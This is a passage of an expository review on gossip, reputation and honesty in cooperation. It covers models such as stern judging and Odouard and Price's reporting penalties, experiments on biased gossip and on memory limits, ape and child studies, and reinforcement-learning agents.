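Despite the biased gossip, people who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation in every treatment. Players could also draw on their own experience, and apart from the bias against rivals, their messages mostly described others' behavior accurately. They disregarded negative messages from people they distrusted, which is one way to keep a rival's slander from spreading.

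### Penalties for false reports

Listeners might also punish a false reporter the way they punish a dealer who lies. In *Tit for Tattling*, Odouard and Price (2022) asked whether one reputation could keep both actions and reports honest. In their first model, agents meet a new partner each round and decide whether to help. Each then tags the other as good or bad, and the other's next partner sees that tag. Everyone follows stern judging, the rule that it is good to help good partners and to refuse bad ones.

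This arrangement isn't stable, because an agent's payoff depends on its actions and its own tag, but never on the tags it gives to others. An agent that tags everyone as good therefore does as well as an honest one. If such agents became common, refusing to help would go unpunished.

In the second model, an observer watches each agent with probability p per round and sees both what happened and the tag the agent gives. The observer tags the agent as bad if the agent gives a tag the observer would not have given, or stays silent when it should have reported. Another agent may be watching the observer, and so on. The chain has no maximum length, but when p is 10% it contains only 0.11 observers on average. No agent knows whether it is being watched, so even the last observer in a chain has a reason to report honestly.

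Let e be the chance that either the tag or the next partner's response to it goes wrong. With B again the benefit of being helped, a false tag reduces the payoff of the agent that gives it by an average of

p(1 − p)δ(1 − 2e)B/[1 − p(1 − p)δ].

If B is 3, p is 10%, δ is 0.9 and e is 5%, the loss from a false tag is 0.24, about a quarter of what an agent gives up by helping (C = 1). In the model, any loss deters misreporting because agents gain nothing from it. But a reporter who gained 0.5 by smearing a rival would still misreport.

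More frequent checks wouldn't solve this. Each agent has only one tag, so an observer's judgment of its reporting replaces the earlier judgment of its helping. With these values, agents stop helping once p exceeds about 43%, and even at that point an agent that gives a false tag loses only 0.76. Separate records for helping and reporting would avoid the conflict, but partners would have to remember both.

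Occasional mistakes are useful in the model because they expose agents that never give bad tags. If nobody ever made a mistake, nobody would deserve a bad tag, and these agents could spread unnoticed.

Odouard and Price also point out a danger in passing on verdicts instead of facts. Calling someone "bad" is quick and spares the listener a long history of who refused whom, but a reporter with unusual standards spreads those standards along with the news. A listener who heard what happened could judge it by their own rule.

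### A stake in the listener or the target

A reporter who cares what happens to the listener may be honest even without a penalty for lying. In the begging game, a chick loses something when its parent does, because the two are related. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to gossip. The gossiper has one stake in the listener's payoff and another in the target's, and either stake can be negative if the gossiper and that person are rivals. The gossiper does better by being honest when the sum of the two payoffs, each weighted by the gossiper's stake in it, is higher after a true report than after a false one.

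Suppose a neighbour tells a customer about the dealer's car. The customer gains 1 by buying a good car and loses 1 by buying a bad one, while the dealer gains 1 from either sale. Let L be the neighbour's stake in the customer and T the neighbour's stake in the dealer. Praising a good car helps both the customer and the dealer, so the neighbour benefits if L + T is positive. Warning about a bad car helps the customer but hurts the dealer, so the neighbour benefits if L is greater than T. The neighbour is therefore honest about both kinds of car only if L is greater than the absolute value of T.

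The customer's sister easily meets this condition. The dealer's brother will praise every car. A competing dealer who hardly knows the customer will warn against every car, including the good ones. A stranger with no stake in the dealer or the customer has no reason to lie or to bother telling the truth.

A stake in other people's welfare doesn't always make a gossiper honest. Suppose the listener is deciding whether to give up C so that the target gains B, and the gossiper weights the target's welfare by T and the listener's by L. The gossiper will truthfully call a generous target generous if T × B is greater than L × C, and a selfish target selfish if T × B is less than L × C. A gossiper with the same stakes in both cases would say the same thing about everyone, and a listener who realised this would learn nothing.

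The model assumes that listeners believe everything they hear, so it shows what gossipers would like to say to people who would believe them. A sensible listener would consider what the gossiper stands to gain and discount the report accordingly. Wu and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested their predictions directly, but the few studies they could compare with the model fitted it. For example, people tend to speak well of friends and badly of rivals.

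### Experiments in which lying brought little gain

Much of the evidence that gossip supports cooperation comes from experiments in which participants had nothing to gain by lying. In their review of reputation research, Giardini and colleagues note that most experiments either only led participants to expect gossip or let them gossip without any conflict of interest.

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) ran a well-known experiment with 14 groups of nine students. Players decided whether to give money to a partner who couldn't pay them back directly. Sometimes they saw what the partner had done earlier, and sometimes a comment that another player had written. According to a press account quoted in *facts are no match for gossip* (Bownds, 2007), players gave more readily after compliments such as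 "generous player" and less readily after insults such as "nasty miser", and most of the gossip was accurate.

Gossip still influenced players when they could also see the record it described. As in the earlier example, they were counting the same evidence twice, because the gossip added nothing about the partner's behaviour that they couldn't see for themselves. They may, however, have learned from it how others interpreted that behaviour.

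It is less clear whether gossip promotes cooperation as well as direct observation does. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, point out that many experiments compare gossip with no information, which can show that information helps but not that gossip is a good source of it. They report that Sommerfeld and colleagues found less cooperation with single comments based on incomplete information than with direct observation, but that in a second experiment, published in 2008, comments based on a player's full record produced more cooperation than observation did.

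Participants were also fairly honest in an experiment by Fehr and Sutter that Testori and colleagues describe. About 75% of messages were true, 7% were false and the rest were unclear. Participants had little to gain from lying, so the results show only that people don't often lie without a reason, not that reputation keeps them honest.

The effect of inaccurate gossip may depend on where the inaccuracy comes from. Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will any gossip do*, studied trust games, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some of it back. A player's previous partner passed information about that player to the next one. According to Testori and colleagues, cooperation was lower when the experimenters distorted the messages than when people received accurate summaries. But when the inaccuracy came from the players' own lies, it seemed to increase cooperation.

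This is probably because most of these lies were exaggerations, which made generous partners sound more generous and selfish ones more selfish. Listeners can still learn from an exaggeration whom to trust, but a random error, like the mistaken 20% of reports in the earlier example, sometimes makes an honest dealer look like a liar.

### Experiments in which a lie could pay

In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) studied what happens when gossipers have more to gain from lying. They had 320 people play one-shot trust games and pass messages to each other, with some of the gossipers competing. Lies made up a sizeable minority of messages and were twice as common under competition, but trust did not noticeably fall. Even in competition, most liars exaggerated to help the listener, and only a minority tried to harm them.

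Listeners might keep malicious lies rare if they could catch and punish the gossipers who tell them. Fonseca and Peters, in *Is It Costly to Deceive*, found that people are good at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward gossipers for honesty. A listener who detects a lie can protect themselves by ignoring it, but this deters the liar only if listeners also treat that person differently afterwards. Odouard and Price's model assumes that they do.

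Gossipers can also avoid blame by attributing a claim to someone else. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021), Giardini, Vilone and colleagues had 160 students in Valencia contribute to a common pool in groups of four. Between games, the students could send ready-made messages claiming that another player did or did not cooperate. Each message began with "I know that" or "Someone told me that". Two randomly chosen leaders then picked teams for a final, more profitable game, so players had a reason to make themselves look good or others look bad. In half of the sessions, only the team that contributed more was paid for that game.

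| | "I know that" | "Someone told me that" |
|---|---|---|
| True to what the sender had seen or heard | 62.1% | 56.4% |
| Contradicted what the sender had seen or heard | 21.8% | 39.0% |
| Sender had no such experience or had heard no such report | 16.1% | 4.6% |

Players were much more likely to reverse the facts when they attributed a claim to someone else. A message that accurately repeated a false rumour also counted as true, so second-hand messages were probably even less reliable than the table suggests. A listener would be right to give them less weight.

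In the sessions where only one team was paid, players who contributed more to the pool also sent a larger share of truthful messages. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues argue that generous players benefit from accurate gossip because it helps leaders pick them, while selfish players benefit when nobody knows what to believe. If this holds elsewhere, a listener can learn something about a gossiper's honesty from how that person treats others. But the relationship was weak, and not significant in the sessions where both teams were paid.

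Paying people for a good reputation can also affect how informative it is. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020), 160 people in Budapest played prisoner's dilemmas, gossiped with smiley faces and scored each other from 0 to 100. In some sessions, players could give everyone full marks. In others, they had a fixed budget of points, so a high score for one player left less for the rest. The scores were either symbolic or worth money to the recipient.

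| Scores | Cooperation before gossip | When gossip began |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, symbolic | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Unlimited, paid | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Limited, symbolic | 21.6% | 28.4% |
| Limited, paid | 21.1% | 32.9% |

Only the increase with limited, paid scores was statistically significant, and it soon faded. When scores were paid but unlimited, players gave an average of 68 points, and scores had less influence on whom they cooperated with. People give praise easily when it takes nothing away from anyone else, and the next person learns little from it.

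Limited, paid scores gave players the clearest reason to lie about each other, and they did send more negative messages about people with high scores. But this was also the only treatment in which, over the whole experiment, players cooperated more with people who had been more cooperative overall. Similarly, in a later experiment by Samu and Takács, cooperation averaged 43.7% under high competition and 31.7% under low competition, although gossip about rivals was biased. Wanting a good reputation can apparently make up for some dishonest gossip.

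In simulations, however, gossip can reduce cooperation. Testori and colleagues compared agents who report truthfully, agents who call every previous partner uncooperative, and agents who report only bad experiences. When partners met at random, the last two kinds of gossip reduced cooperation well below the level that agents reached from their own experience. Truthful gossip raised cooperation above that level only when more than half of the agents were inclined to cooperate at the start, because accurate reports in a mostly selfish group spread news of uncooperative behavior faster.

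When agents could choose their partners, cooperation rose from 15–25% to 85–90%, and the motive for gossiping hardly mattered. Agents could stay with partners who had treated them well, so they relied less on gossip.

Agents in these simulations believed every report, even from agents who accused everyone, so the results show how malicious gossip affects credulous listeners. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) likewise found that cooperation collapses when agents can deceive strategically. Cooperation holds up better in other models, where a fixed share of reports is wrong. Giardini and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to this difference. A fixed error rate stays constant, whereas lies become more common when they benefit the liar.

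### How much gossip does agreement take?

Even honest reporters can disagree if they saw different things, which is a serious problem under stern judging. Many models assume that people gossip quickly enough to agree. A rough calculation shows how much gossip this would take.

Suppose each of N people forms an opinion of Bob from a different one of his acts. Pairs then meet at random, and each time one person adopts the other's opinion of him. Two people are certain to agree once their opinions come from the same original observer. After M conversations about Bob, the chance of this for a random pair is about

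1 − e^(−2M/[N(N − 1)]).

A group of 50 needs about 850 conversations, or 17 per person, before half of all pairs share a source. A group of 500 needs about 173 per person. If people consult the same neighbour instead, only 35 people in the group of 50 need to ask, once each. But this neighbour's mistakes, and any grudges, then spread to everyone who asked.

People need to agree only partly about who has a good reputation. Suppose they follow stern judging and misjudge 2% of acts, and the recipient of help gains three times what the donor gives up. Helping only people with good reputations is then worthwhile once about 18% of pairs share a source. This takes about five conversations per person, or 21 people consulting the same neighbour. But they would have to do this for every member of the group, and again whenever they formed new opinions.

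Biased gossip can make agreement either more or less useful. In the next table, 20% of pairs share a source and some verdicts change as they are passed on. The table shows how much helping someone the donor considers good, rather than refusing, raises the share of people who think well of the donor. This gain in reputation has to exceed 33 percentage points for helping to be worthwhile.

| Bias in gossip | Gain in reputation from helping (percentage points) |
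|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| 5% of good verdicts turn bad | 29 |
| 20% of good verdicts turn bad | 13 |
| 5% of bad verdicts turn good | 40 |
| 20% of bad verdicts turn good | 47 |
| 80% of bad verdicts turn good | 19 |

A little slander is enough to make helping no longer worthwhile for donors, because it takes away some of the good reputation they earn and makes people disagree more about who deserves help. Mildly generous gossip has the opposite effect, because many negative judgments come from disagreement and correcting them brings opinions closer together. But if gossipers excuse nearly everyone, donors lose little by refusing to help, and helping is again not worthwhile.

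Generous gossip may not have this benefit when the offence is lying. If observers condemn every lie, whoever it was told to, they can judge the liar without agreeing on the victim's reputation. Softening bad judgments then mainly protects liars, though it also protects people who were wrongly accused.

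## What each kind of reputation demands of memory and recognition

A complaint about the dealer can hurt him only if people connect it with the right dealer. Every penalty described so far assumes that agents recognise the liar when they next meet and remember something about what happened. How much they must recognise and remember depends on how they learn about each other.

| Kind of reputation | Whom to recognise | What to store | What to infer |
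|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The sender | One record per partner, and each claim until the facts come out | Whether the claim was false or the receiver misjudged it |
| Indirect, judging the act alone | The sender | One record per group member, and any overheard claims | What the claim meant to its recipient, and whether it was false |
| Indirect, judging the act by its recipient | The sender and the recipient | The same, with an up-to-date standing for every possible recipient | Whether the recipient deserved it |
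| Reported | The reporter, and the sender by name or description | A record of each sender and of each reporter's reliability | What the report means, what the reporter stands to gain, and whether two reports share a source |

Reported reputation also requires language or something like it, because a report usually concerns someone who isn't there.

### Nineteen partners and 190 pairs

An agent in a group of 20 needs 19 records for direct reputation, one for each partner. To remember how the members of each pair in the group have treated each other, it would need 190 records, ten times as many.

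An observer rarely needs to remember individual incidents. Under stern judging, an observer who sees Ann refuse to help Bob recalls Bob's standing, updates Ann's, and can then forget the incident. The observer still stores only 19 standings, but must watch more encounters and identify two individuals in each.

An observer needs the longer history only if it may have to change its mind. If it later learns that Bob never deserved his bad reputation, it can't correct its opinion of Ann unless it remembers that she refused Bob. Lies place a similar demand on memory, because a bystander who overhears the dealer's fuel figure has to remember the figure and the car until someone finds out the truth.

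The number of reports can grow even faster. Each of the other 19 members can talk about 18 people besides themselves and the listener, which makes 342 reporter-target pairs. A listener could manage with 38 numbers, two for each member, to track their honesty as a sender and their reliability as a reporter. But it would forget who had accused whom, and couldn't tell two independent accusations from one heard twice.

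| Size of group | Standings to store | Pairs to watch | Combinations of reporter and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 19 | 190 | 342 |
| 126 | 125 | 7,875 | 15,500 |

The group in the last row is about the size of a real social network. *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate of around 125 people, based on English Christmas-card lists. Nobody can watch all 7,875 pairs in a network of this size, so most people must rely on reports or do without information about most of the others.

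### What a single score leaves out

An agent can shrink each record to a number or two. The parent bird that limits begging needs only a count of pleas and a count of meals. A taxi firm could keep a score from 0 to 100 for its dealer instead of remembering individual sales. After each sale, it would move the score a tenth of the way towards 100 if the dealer's claim was true, or towards 0 if it was false. One lie would reduce a perfect score to 90, and after 22 true claims only about a tenth of the damage would remain.

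With smaller steps, a lie affects the score for longer, so the firm forgives more slowly, but the firm also takes longer to notice that a previously honest dealer has started lying.

A score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A dealer who told the truth in 9 sales out of 10 has the same average as one who did so in 900 out of 1,000, though the firm should be much surer about the second. Keeping separate running counts of true and false claims solves this problem. It also lets two firms with separate evidence combine it by adding their counts, which they couldn't do correctly with averages alone.

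Even two counts leave out what the claims were about and how much was at stake. A dealer who lies about one expensive car in ten has the same counts as one who lies about one cheap car in ten, so a sender can build trust by telling the truth about small matters before telling a large lie. A receiver could keep separate counts for each subject, as vervet monkeys seem to do when they distrust a caller's leopard alarms but not its eagle alarms. With 19 partners and five subjects, the receiver would need 95 records instead of 19.

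### How well do people remember a partner's last act?

In many models of direct reputation, agents need to remember even less than a score. In tit-for-tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies each partner's last act, so it has to remember only one act per partner. Stevens and colleagues tested whether people can remember that much.

In an experiment in Berlin, 216 people saw photographs of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners, each with a name and an action, such as "Ulrich cooperates". In later rounds, they saw each partner again in random order, said what he had done last time, and then learned his new action. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer. Anyone who guessed would be wrong half the time.

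The next table gives the error rates and shows how they would weaken a mild punishment for lying. Suppose a receiver distrusts a sender for one round after a lie but misremembers the sender's last act with probability e. The receiver then believes an honest sender with probability 1 − e and a liar with probability e, so a lie reduces the sender's expected future payoff by δ(1 − 2e)v.

| Partners to remember | Errors | Largest gain from a lie that one round of distrust can deter (δ = 0.9, v = 1) |
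|---|---|---|
| Any number, with perfect memory | 0% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 9.5% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 22.5% | 0.50 |
| 15 | 24.0% | 0.47 |

With 10 or 15 partners, people performed as if they were guessing on almost half of the trials. The main problem was interference from other encounters. When the same partner appeared twice in a row, people were wrong less than 10% of the time, but one encounter with someone else in between doubled the error rate. Playing more rounds with each partner made no overall difference.

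Stevens and colleagues then gave this kind of forgetting to simulated players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who always defected took over 83% of the populations, and players with a grim trigger took over the rest. Only 6% of choices in the final populations were cooperative. Even when the players had the better memory of people who had tracked five partners, only 13% of choices were cooperative.

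The collapse was so severe partly because of the strategies involved. Under tit-for-tat, a player who wrongly remembers a defection defects, the partner retaliates, and the two keep retaliating in turn. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. A player who is wrong 24% of the time has only an 8% chance of correctly remembering nine cooperative acts in a row. Forgetting may do less harm to honest signalling, because a sender whom a receiver wrongly ignores can keep telling the truth and has no need to retaliate by lying. In the table, the deterrent therefore weakens by only about half.

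The memory task was also unusually hard in one way, because the computer chose every action at random. Participants could therefore learn nothing about a partner's character from his past behaviour, and forming an impression of him didn't help. The task was otherwise easier than real life, since participants had to remember only a few partners for only a few minutes.

*Is Cooperative Memory Special?* (Winke and Stevens, 2017) tested whether people remember partners' actions better when the task feels more like dealing with a possible cheat. Participants tracked which of ten partners helped prepare a school presentation, or which read a newspaper at breakfast. Some also lost money if they forgot that a partner hadn't helped or hadn't read the newspaper.

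Neither the story nor the financial penalty affected how much people remembered. The 48 participants with usable data remembered 80.9% of actions in the cooperative story and 81.4% in the newspaper story. They remembered failures to cooperate slightly better than cooperation, but they also remembered people who hadn't read the newspaper better than people who had. This looks like a general tendency to remember negative statements rather than a special memory for cheats.

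In a second experiment, 80 students in Nebraska remembered only 67% of actions. Those who listed more social contacts from the past month did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.32). Winke and Stevens point out that listing contacts is a memory task too, so people with good memories could do better at both. Social life might also train memory, or good memory might help people keep up with more contacts.

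### Remembering what kind of person someone is

People remember how partners behaved far better when the partners behave consistently. Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, had 126 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of 20 computer partners. Some partners always defected, and the rest played tit-for-tat. Participants didn't know that a memory test would follow. Ten minutes later, and again after about a week, they looked at the 20 partners' faces mixed with 20 new ones, said which they had seen before, and sorted those into cooperators and defectors.

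The analysis covered the 99 participants who had cooperated enough to see how the tit-for-tat partners behaved. These participants recognised 99% of the old faces after ten minutes and 98% after a week, and mistook fewer than 1% of the new faces for old ones. They were also good at sorting partners into types both times, although they had more partners to remember than anyone in the earlier experiment.

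Ten encounters with a consistent partner all support the same impression, whereas in the earlier task each new act made the previous answer obsolete. Volstorf and colleagues add that someone who remembers partners by type can overlook an occasional lapse by a good partner or error in their own memory. But someone who remembers the dealer as honest may not notice when he stops being honest. The experiment didn't test how quickly people revise a type, because every defector in it defected from the start.

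People could reduce the load further by remembering only the exceptions. If four of 20 partners are cheats, a person can remember those four and treat everyone else as honest. Volstorf and colleagues tested this idea against the theory that people remember cheats especially well. When half of the partners were cheats, most participants remembered cheats and cooperators equally well, which counts against a special memory for cheats. When cheats were rare, 89% of participants remembered them better, and when cooperators were rare, 93% remembered cooperators better.

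But Volstorf and colleagues corrected for guessing in a way that favours whichever type is rarer. They subtracted the score that someone would get by guessing in proportion to how common each type seemed. If defectors make up 20% of partners, a participant who classifies everyone perfectly scores 80 points above chance on defectors but only 20 on cooperators, despite remembering both types equally well. Work by Bell and colleagues, which Volstorf and colleagues cite, is better evidence of an advantage for the rarer type because it found one using a statistical model that separates memory from guessing.

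If people do remember exceptions, they will remember the liars in a mostly honest market and the honest dealers in a dishonest one. Someone who remembers only the known cheats will treat a new cheat as honest, so this habit leaves honest people exposed to strangers.

An act can also be more memorable when it contradicts expectations based on appearance. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*, had people invest money with 40 partners. Half of the partners looked trustworthy and half did not, and half of each group cheated. In a surprise memory test, participants were best at remembering that a partner had cheated when that partner looked trustworthy. When they couldn't remember, they tended to guess that trustworthy-looking partners had cooperated. Remembering surprises well is useful because it corrects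 the cases where such guesses would be wrong.

### Forgetting the act or confusing the actor

A receiver can remember correctly that someone lied and still blame the wrong person. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* allows for this in a model of people who play several games at once and sometimes attribute what happened in one game to another game.

Confusing one partner with another has different effects from misremembering what a partner did. Suppose one partner in 20 is a liar. If a receiver misremembers 20% of records, swapping good and bad, it trusts the liar 20% of the time and distrusts each honest partner 20% of the time. If it instead mistakes its partner for a random other one 20% of the time, it still trusts the liar 20% of the time, but it distrusts each honest partner only about 1% of the time, because the record it recalls usually belongs to another honest partner.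 In a mostly honest group, confusion over identity protects liars and does little harm to honest senders. In a mostly dishonest group, it does the most harm to the few honest senders.

Bystanders can make this kind of mistake in more ways. An observer that judges an act by who receives it can misidentify either the actor or the recipient. If it identifies each correctly 90% of the time, it identifies both correctly only 81% of the time.

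### Do people take the recipient into account?

Simple standing and stern judging, unlike image scoring, require observers to know the recipient's reputation, which researchers call second-order information. Milinski and colleagues (*Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, 2001) tested which of these approaches people use by including in each group a player who never gave anything. Under simple standing, the others could refuse to give to this player without harming their own reputations. The results fitted image scoring better than simple standing.

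Memory is one possible reason. To excuse a refusal, players had to remember who had refused whom and what the refused player had done before. Participants in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments judged a refusal less harshly when they read in a short story that the recipient often skipped work. People can evidently use second-order information when it is given to them, but they may not collect it and keep it up to date for everyone they know.

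### Reputation among distracted people

If reputation depends on memory, distracting people with a second task should affect how they treat each other. Experiments have found such effects, but not always in the same direction.

In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) gave half of their participants a memory task between rounds. According to Stevens and colleagues, people without the task seemed to take their partner's last two moves into account, while people with it seemed to react only to the last one. With less free memory, people still reciprocated but used a simpler rule.

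Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, found that a heavier memory load can increase cooperation. They had 83 people in Japan play a prisoner's dilemma, one partner at a time, in a group that gained and lost members. The partners were computer programs whose behaviour changed over time, though the participants believed they were playing with people. As the group grew, participants copied their partner's last move less often and cooperated more.

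The researchers compared several models of these choices and concluded that group size didn't increase cooperation directly. In a larger group, more time passed between meetings with the same partner, so participants were less sure what that partner had done. The less sure they were, the more they relied on their general inclination to be kind or selfish. Most were inclined to be kind. Participants cooperated with 65% of newcomers, about whom they had nothing to remember.

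In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) had 101 people classify tones while they played and 105 people play without this distraction. The distracted players cooperated less and, after cooperating themselves, were less likely to pay to punish a partner who had cheated. They were also more inclined to punish regardless of what the partner had done.

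In this last experiment, however, participants met each partner only once and saw the partner's choice on the screen before deciding whether to punish, so they didn't need to remember anyone. The distraction may therefore have affected how they weighed their options, whereas in Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment the difficulty was remembering. Mieth and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which distraction or time pressure increased cooperation, reduced it or had no effect, so distraction probably doesn't consistently make people more or less cooperative.

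When memory is the difficulty, the outcome depends on what people do when they can't remember. Suppose a receiver recalls a sender's record in a given round with probability m. Take a sender that the receiver believes at the moment, and that could gain g by lying. If the receiver trusts anyone it can't remember, a liar loses v in later rounds only when the receiver remembers the lie. If the receiver distrusts anyone it can't remember, honest senders earn v only when the receiver remembers them, and liars earn nothing. The difference between being honest and being a known liar is mv per round in both cases, so honesty pays when

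g ≤ mδv/(1 − δ).

With g at 3, v at 1 and m at 0.5, δ must be at least 0.857, the same threshold as for a firm that catches half of all lies but never forgets one. The receiver's default doesn't change this threshold, only who suffers from forgetting. With a trusting default, known liars keep half of their former income, while with a distrustful one, honest senders lose half of theirs. The Japanese participants mostly defaulted to trust.

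### What apes and children learn by watching

The largest comparison among great apes doesn't clearly support the idea that indirect reputation is harder than direct reputation. The table of demands suggests it should be, because bystanders have to follow an interaction between others.

Herrmann, Keupp and colleagues (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Reputation Formation in Nonhuman Great Apes and Human Children*, tested apes in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and children aged two and a half in Leipzig. In the first study, a nice experimenter tried ten times to hand food to the ape, and a mean one stole it each time. Both then held out food, and the researchers recorded which experimenter the ape approached first. The ape received no food from either, so it learned nothing from the choice itself. Apes went through this four times. Children went through it twice, with bouncing balls instead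 of food and three thefts instead of ten.

In the second study, the nice experimenter tried to give the food or balls to a third person while the subject watched. The table shows the number of subjects and the effect size, which is the average preference for the nice experimenter divided by how much individuals varied. An asterisk marks a preference the researchers counted as statistically significant.

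| | After direct dealings | After watching |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 103 subjects, 0.13 | 101 subjects, 0.24* |
| Bonobos | 33 subjects, −0.01 | 33 subjects, −0.13 |
| Orangutans | 26 subjects, 0.40* | 24 subjects, 0.68* |
| Children | 88 subjects, 0.30* | 75 subjects, 0.09 |

The article gives the children's effect size after watching as 0.38, but the test result printed beside it implies 0.09, the value in the table. A published correction to the article only adds the species' scientific names to the title.

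Chimpanzees preferred the nice experimenter after watching both experimenters, but not after dealing with them directly. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that losing the food may have frustrated the chimpanzees, or that they saw the nice experimenter as unwilling because she never managed to give them anything. If so, watching may sometimes make judgment easier, because a bystander has nothing at stake.

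However, a significant result in one study and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the two differ. Each chimpanzee estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so chance could easily explain a gap of 0.11. The same animals also took part in both studies, and each experimenter kept the same role, so when the chimpanzees chose after watching, they may also have been drawing on their own earlier dealings with the experimenters.

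The set-up may explain the children's failure to choose after watching. Many seemed uncomfortable, and 29% never approached either experimenter. In a third study, 33 children aged two and a half to three watched one adult share toys and another take toys away, in separate scenes with four different games. These children did prefer the adult who shared, with an effect size of 0.45.

Other evidence on apes is mixed. Herrmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees spent more time near a person they had seen giving food, and another in which they developed a preference only after begging from both people, not from watching alone. In all of these experiments the apes had only two people to tell apart and little time to forget. The results show that some apes can form an opinion by watching, but not that apes can keep track of a whole group this way.

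It is no longer safe to assume that infants in their first year reliably prefer those they have seen help others. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported this preference in infants of six months and younger, who favored a character that had helped another over one that had got in its way. In a much larger test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) combined results from 567 infants, aged between about five and ten months, in 37 laboratories. About 49% chose the helper, which is what chance would produce. The preference may still appear later or under other conditions.

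### Is working memory the bottleneck?

In *The psychological foundations of reputation-based cooperation*, Manrique and colleagues (2021) use working memory, the small store that holds information while someone is using it, to explain why complex reputation seems rare outside our species. They argue that a large working memory helps an individual wait for a delayed reward, work out what others know and intend, and create and follow norms. Each of these abilities supports more complex forms of reputation, so they predict that most other animals can manage only simple ones.

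Working memory matters less for keeping the records. Volstorf and colleagues' participants still knew their 20 partners a week later, far longer than working memory lasts. Mieth, Bell and Buchner also repeated their experiment with more than 200 people who did a second task during the game. They still remembered the cheats who had looked trustworthy best, although a separate check confirmed that the second task interfered with working memory.

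The evidence fits better with the idea that people need working memory to act on what they know. Distracted players cooperated less and punished less selectively even when the information they needed was on the screen. Milinski and Wedekind's participants used a simpler rule when they also had to do a memory task.

The animal evidence also fits the argument, but it isn't a strong test. Cleaner fish behave better in front of an audience, and some apes choose between people after watching them, but both would count as simple forms of reputation. A stronger test would compare species that live in similar groups and have as much to gain from reputation, to see whether those with more working memory use more complex forms. Researchers could also ask distracted and undistracted people to judge the same refusals to help. If working memory is the limit, distraction should make people ignore the recipient's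 reputation and use image scoring instead.

### When a shorter memory works better

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, controlled how much of the past people could use. They had 368 students play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a random partner each round. Before each choice, the screen showed what the two players had done in their most recent meetings with each other, from none to four meetings depending on the session. Partners were anonymous, so players couldn't add anything from their own memory.

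Cooperation fell to about 10% when the screen showed no history, and rose above 50% when it showed one to four past meetings. It peaked at around 60% with two meetings, significantly higher than with none or with four. Showing some history therefore made much more difference than changing how many meetings were shown.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer unbroken record of cooperation makes people more confident, so they are less tempted to defect. But people give more weight to defections than to cooperation, and a longer history is more likely to include defections. When a partner cooperated in every displayed meeting, a typical player in their fitted model cooperates 70% of the time if the record covers one meeting, 91% if it covers two and 99% if it covers four. When the partner cooperated in only half of the displayed meetings, the player cooperates 80%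 of the time if the record covers two meetings but 76% if it covers four. Players who had both defected in every displayed meeting also found it harder to start cooperating again when the history covered more than one meeting.

Forgetting can also help when receivers are perfectly rational. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei analyses a seller whose customers see how many of the last K sales were of good quality, but not the order of good and bad sales. A patient seller can earn almost as much as with a binding commitment to good quality, even if K is 1. But customers are guaranteed close to their best possible outcome only if K is below a certain limit.

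A longer record lets more future customers see a bad sale, but it gives each of them less reason to react. A customer who sees only the last sale has good grounds for staying away if it was bad. But if a customer sees 20 sales and one was bad, the seller may well be supplying good quality almost every time, so a customer who cares only about today's purchase will still buy. The seller can then make an occasional bad sale without losing these customers.

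A sender with a long memory can't necessarily exploit a receiver with a short one. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that players who react only to their opponent's last few moves can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, even against an opponent who remembers further back. A taxi firm that looks only at recent sales could therefore still sustain cooperation with a dealer who keeps complete records.

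But the receiver's memory must last long enough to make a lie unprofitable. In Ma and colleagues' game, a player who defected against a cooperator gained 1 point but lost 1 point in each later meeting if cooperation broke down. Two meetings without cooperation were enough to wipe out the gain. In the taxi firm example, a lie brings in three times the monthly value of trust, so a firm that forgot every lie after two months would never deter one.

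## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Most models of reputation start with agents that already follow a rule, such as stern judging, and track whether the rule survives. Artificial agents often have to find a rule for themselves. Some start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error. Others are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of human writing, much of it about people praising, blaming and gossiping about each other.

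### Why trial and error misses cooperation

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) had ten agents learn to play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. An agent that cooperated lost 1 unit of payoff and its partner gained B. After each encounter, both agents were labelled 1 or 0 in a central record using stern judging, with one label in a thousand wrong. Each agent kept a running estimate of its payoff from cooperating and from defecting against partners with each label. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate, but one time in ten it chose at random.

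With B at 5, the agents cooperated barely more than when the record did not depend on their behaviour. Even with B at 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others who do well, predict at least 70% cooperation with the same assessment rule and B at 5.
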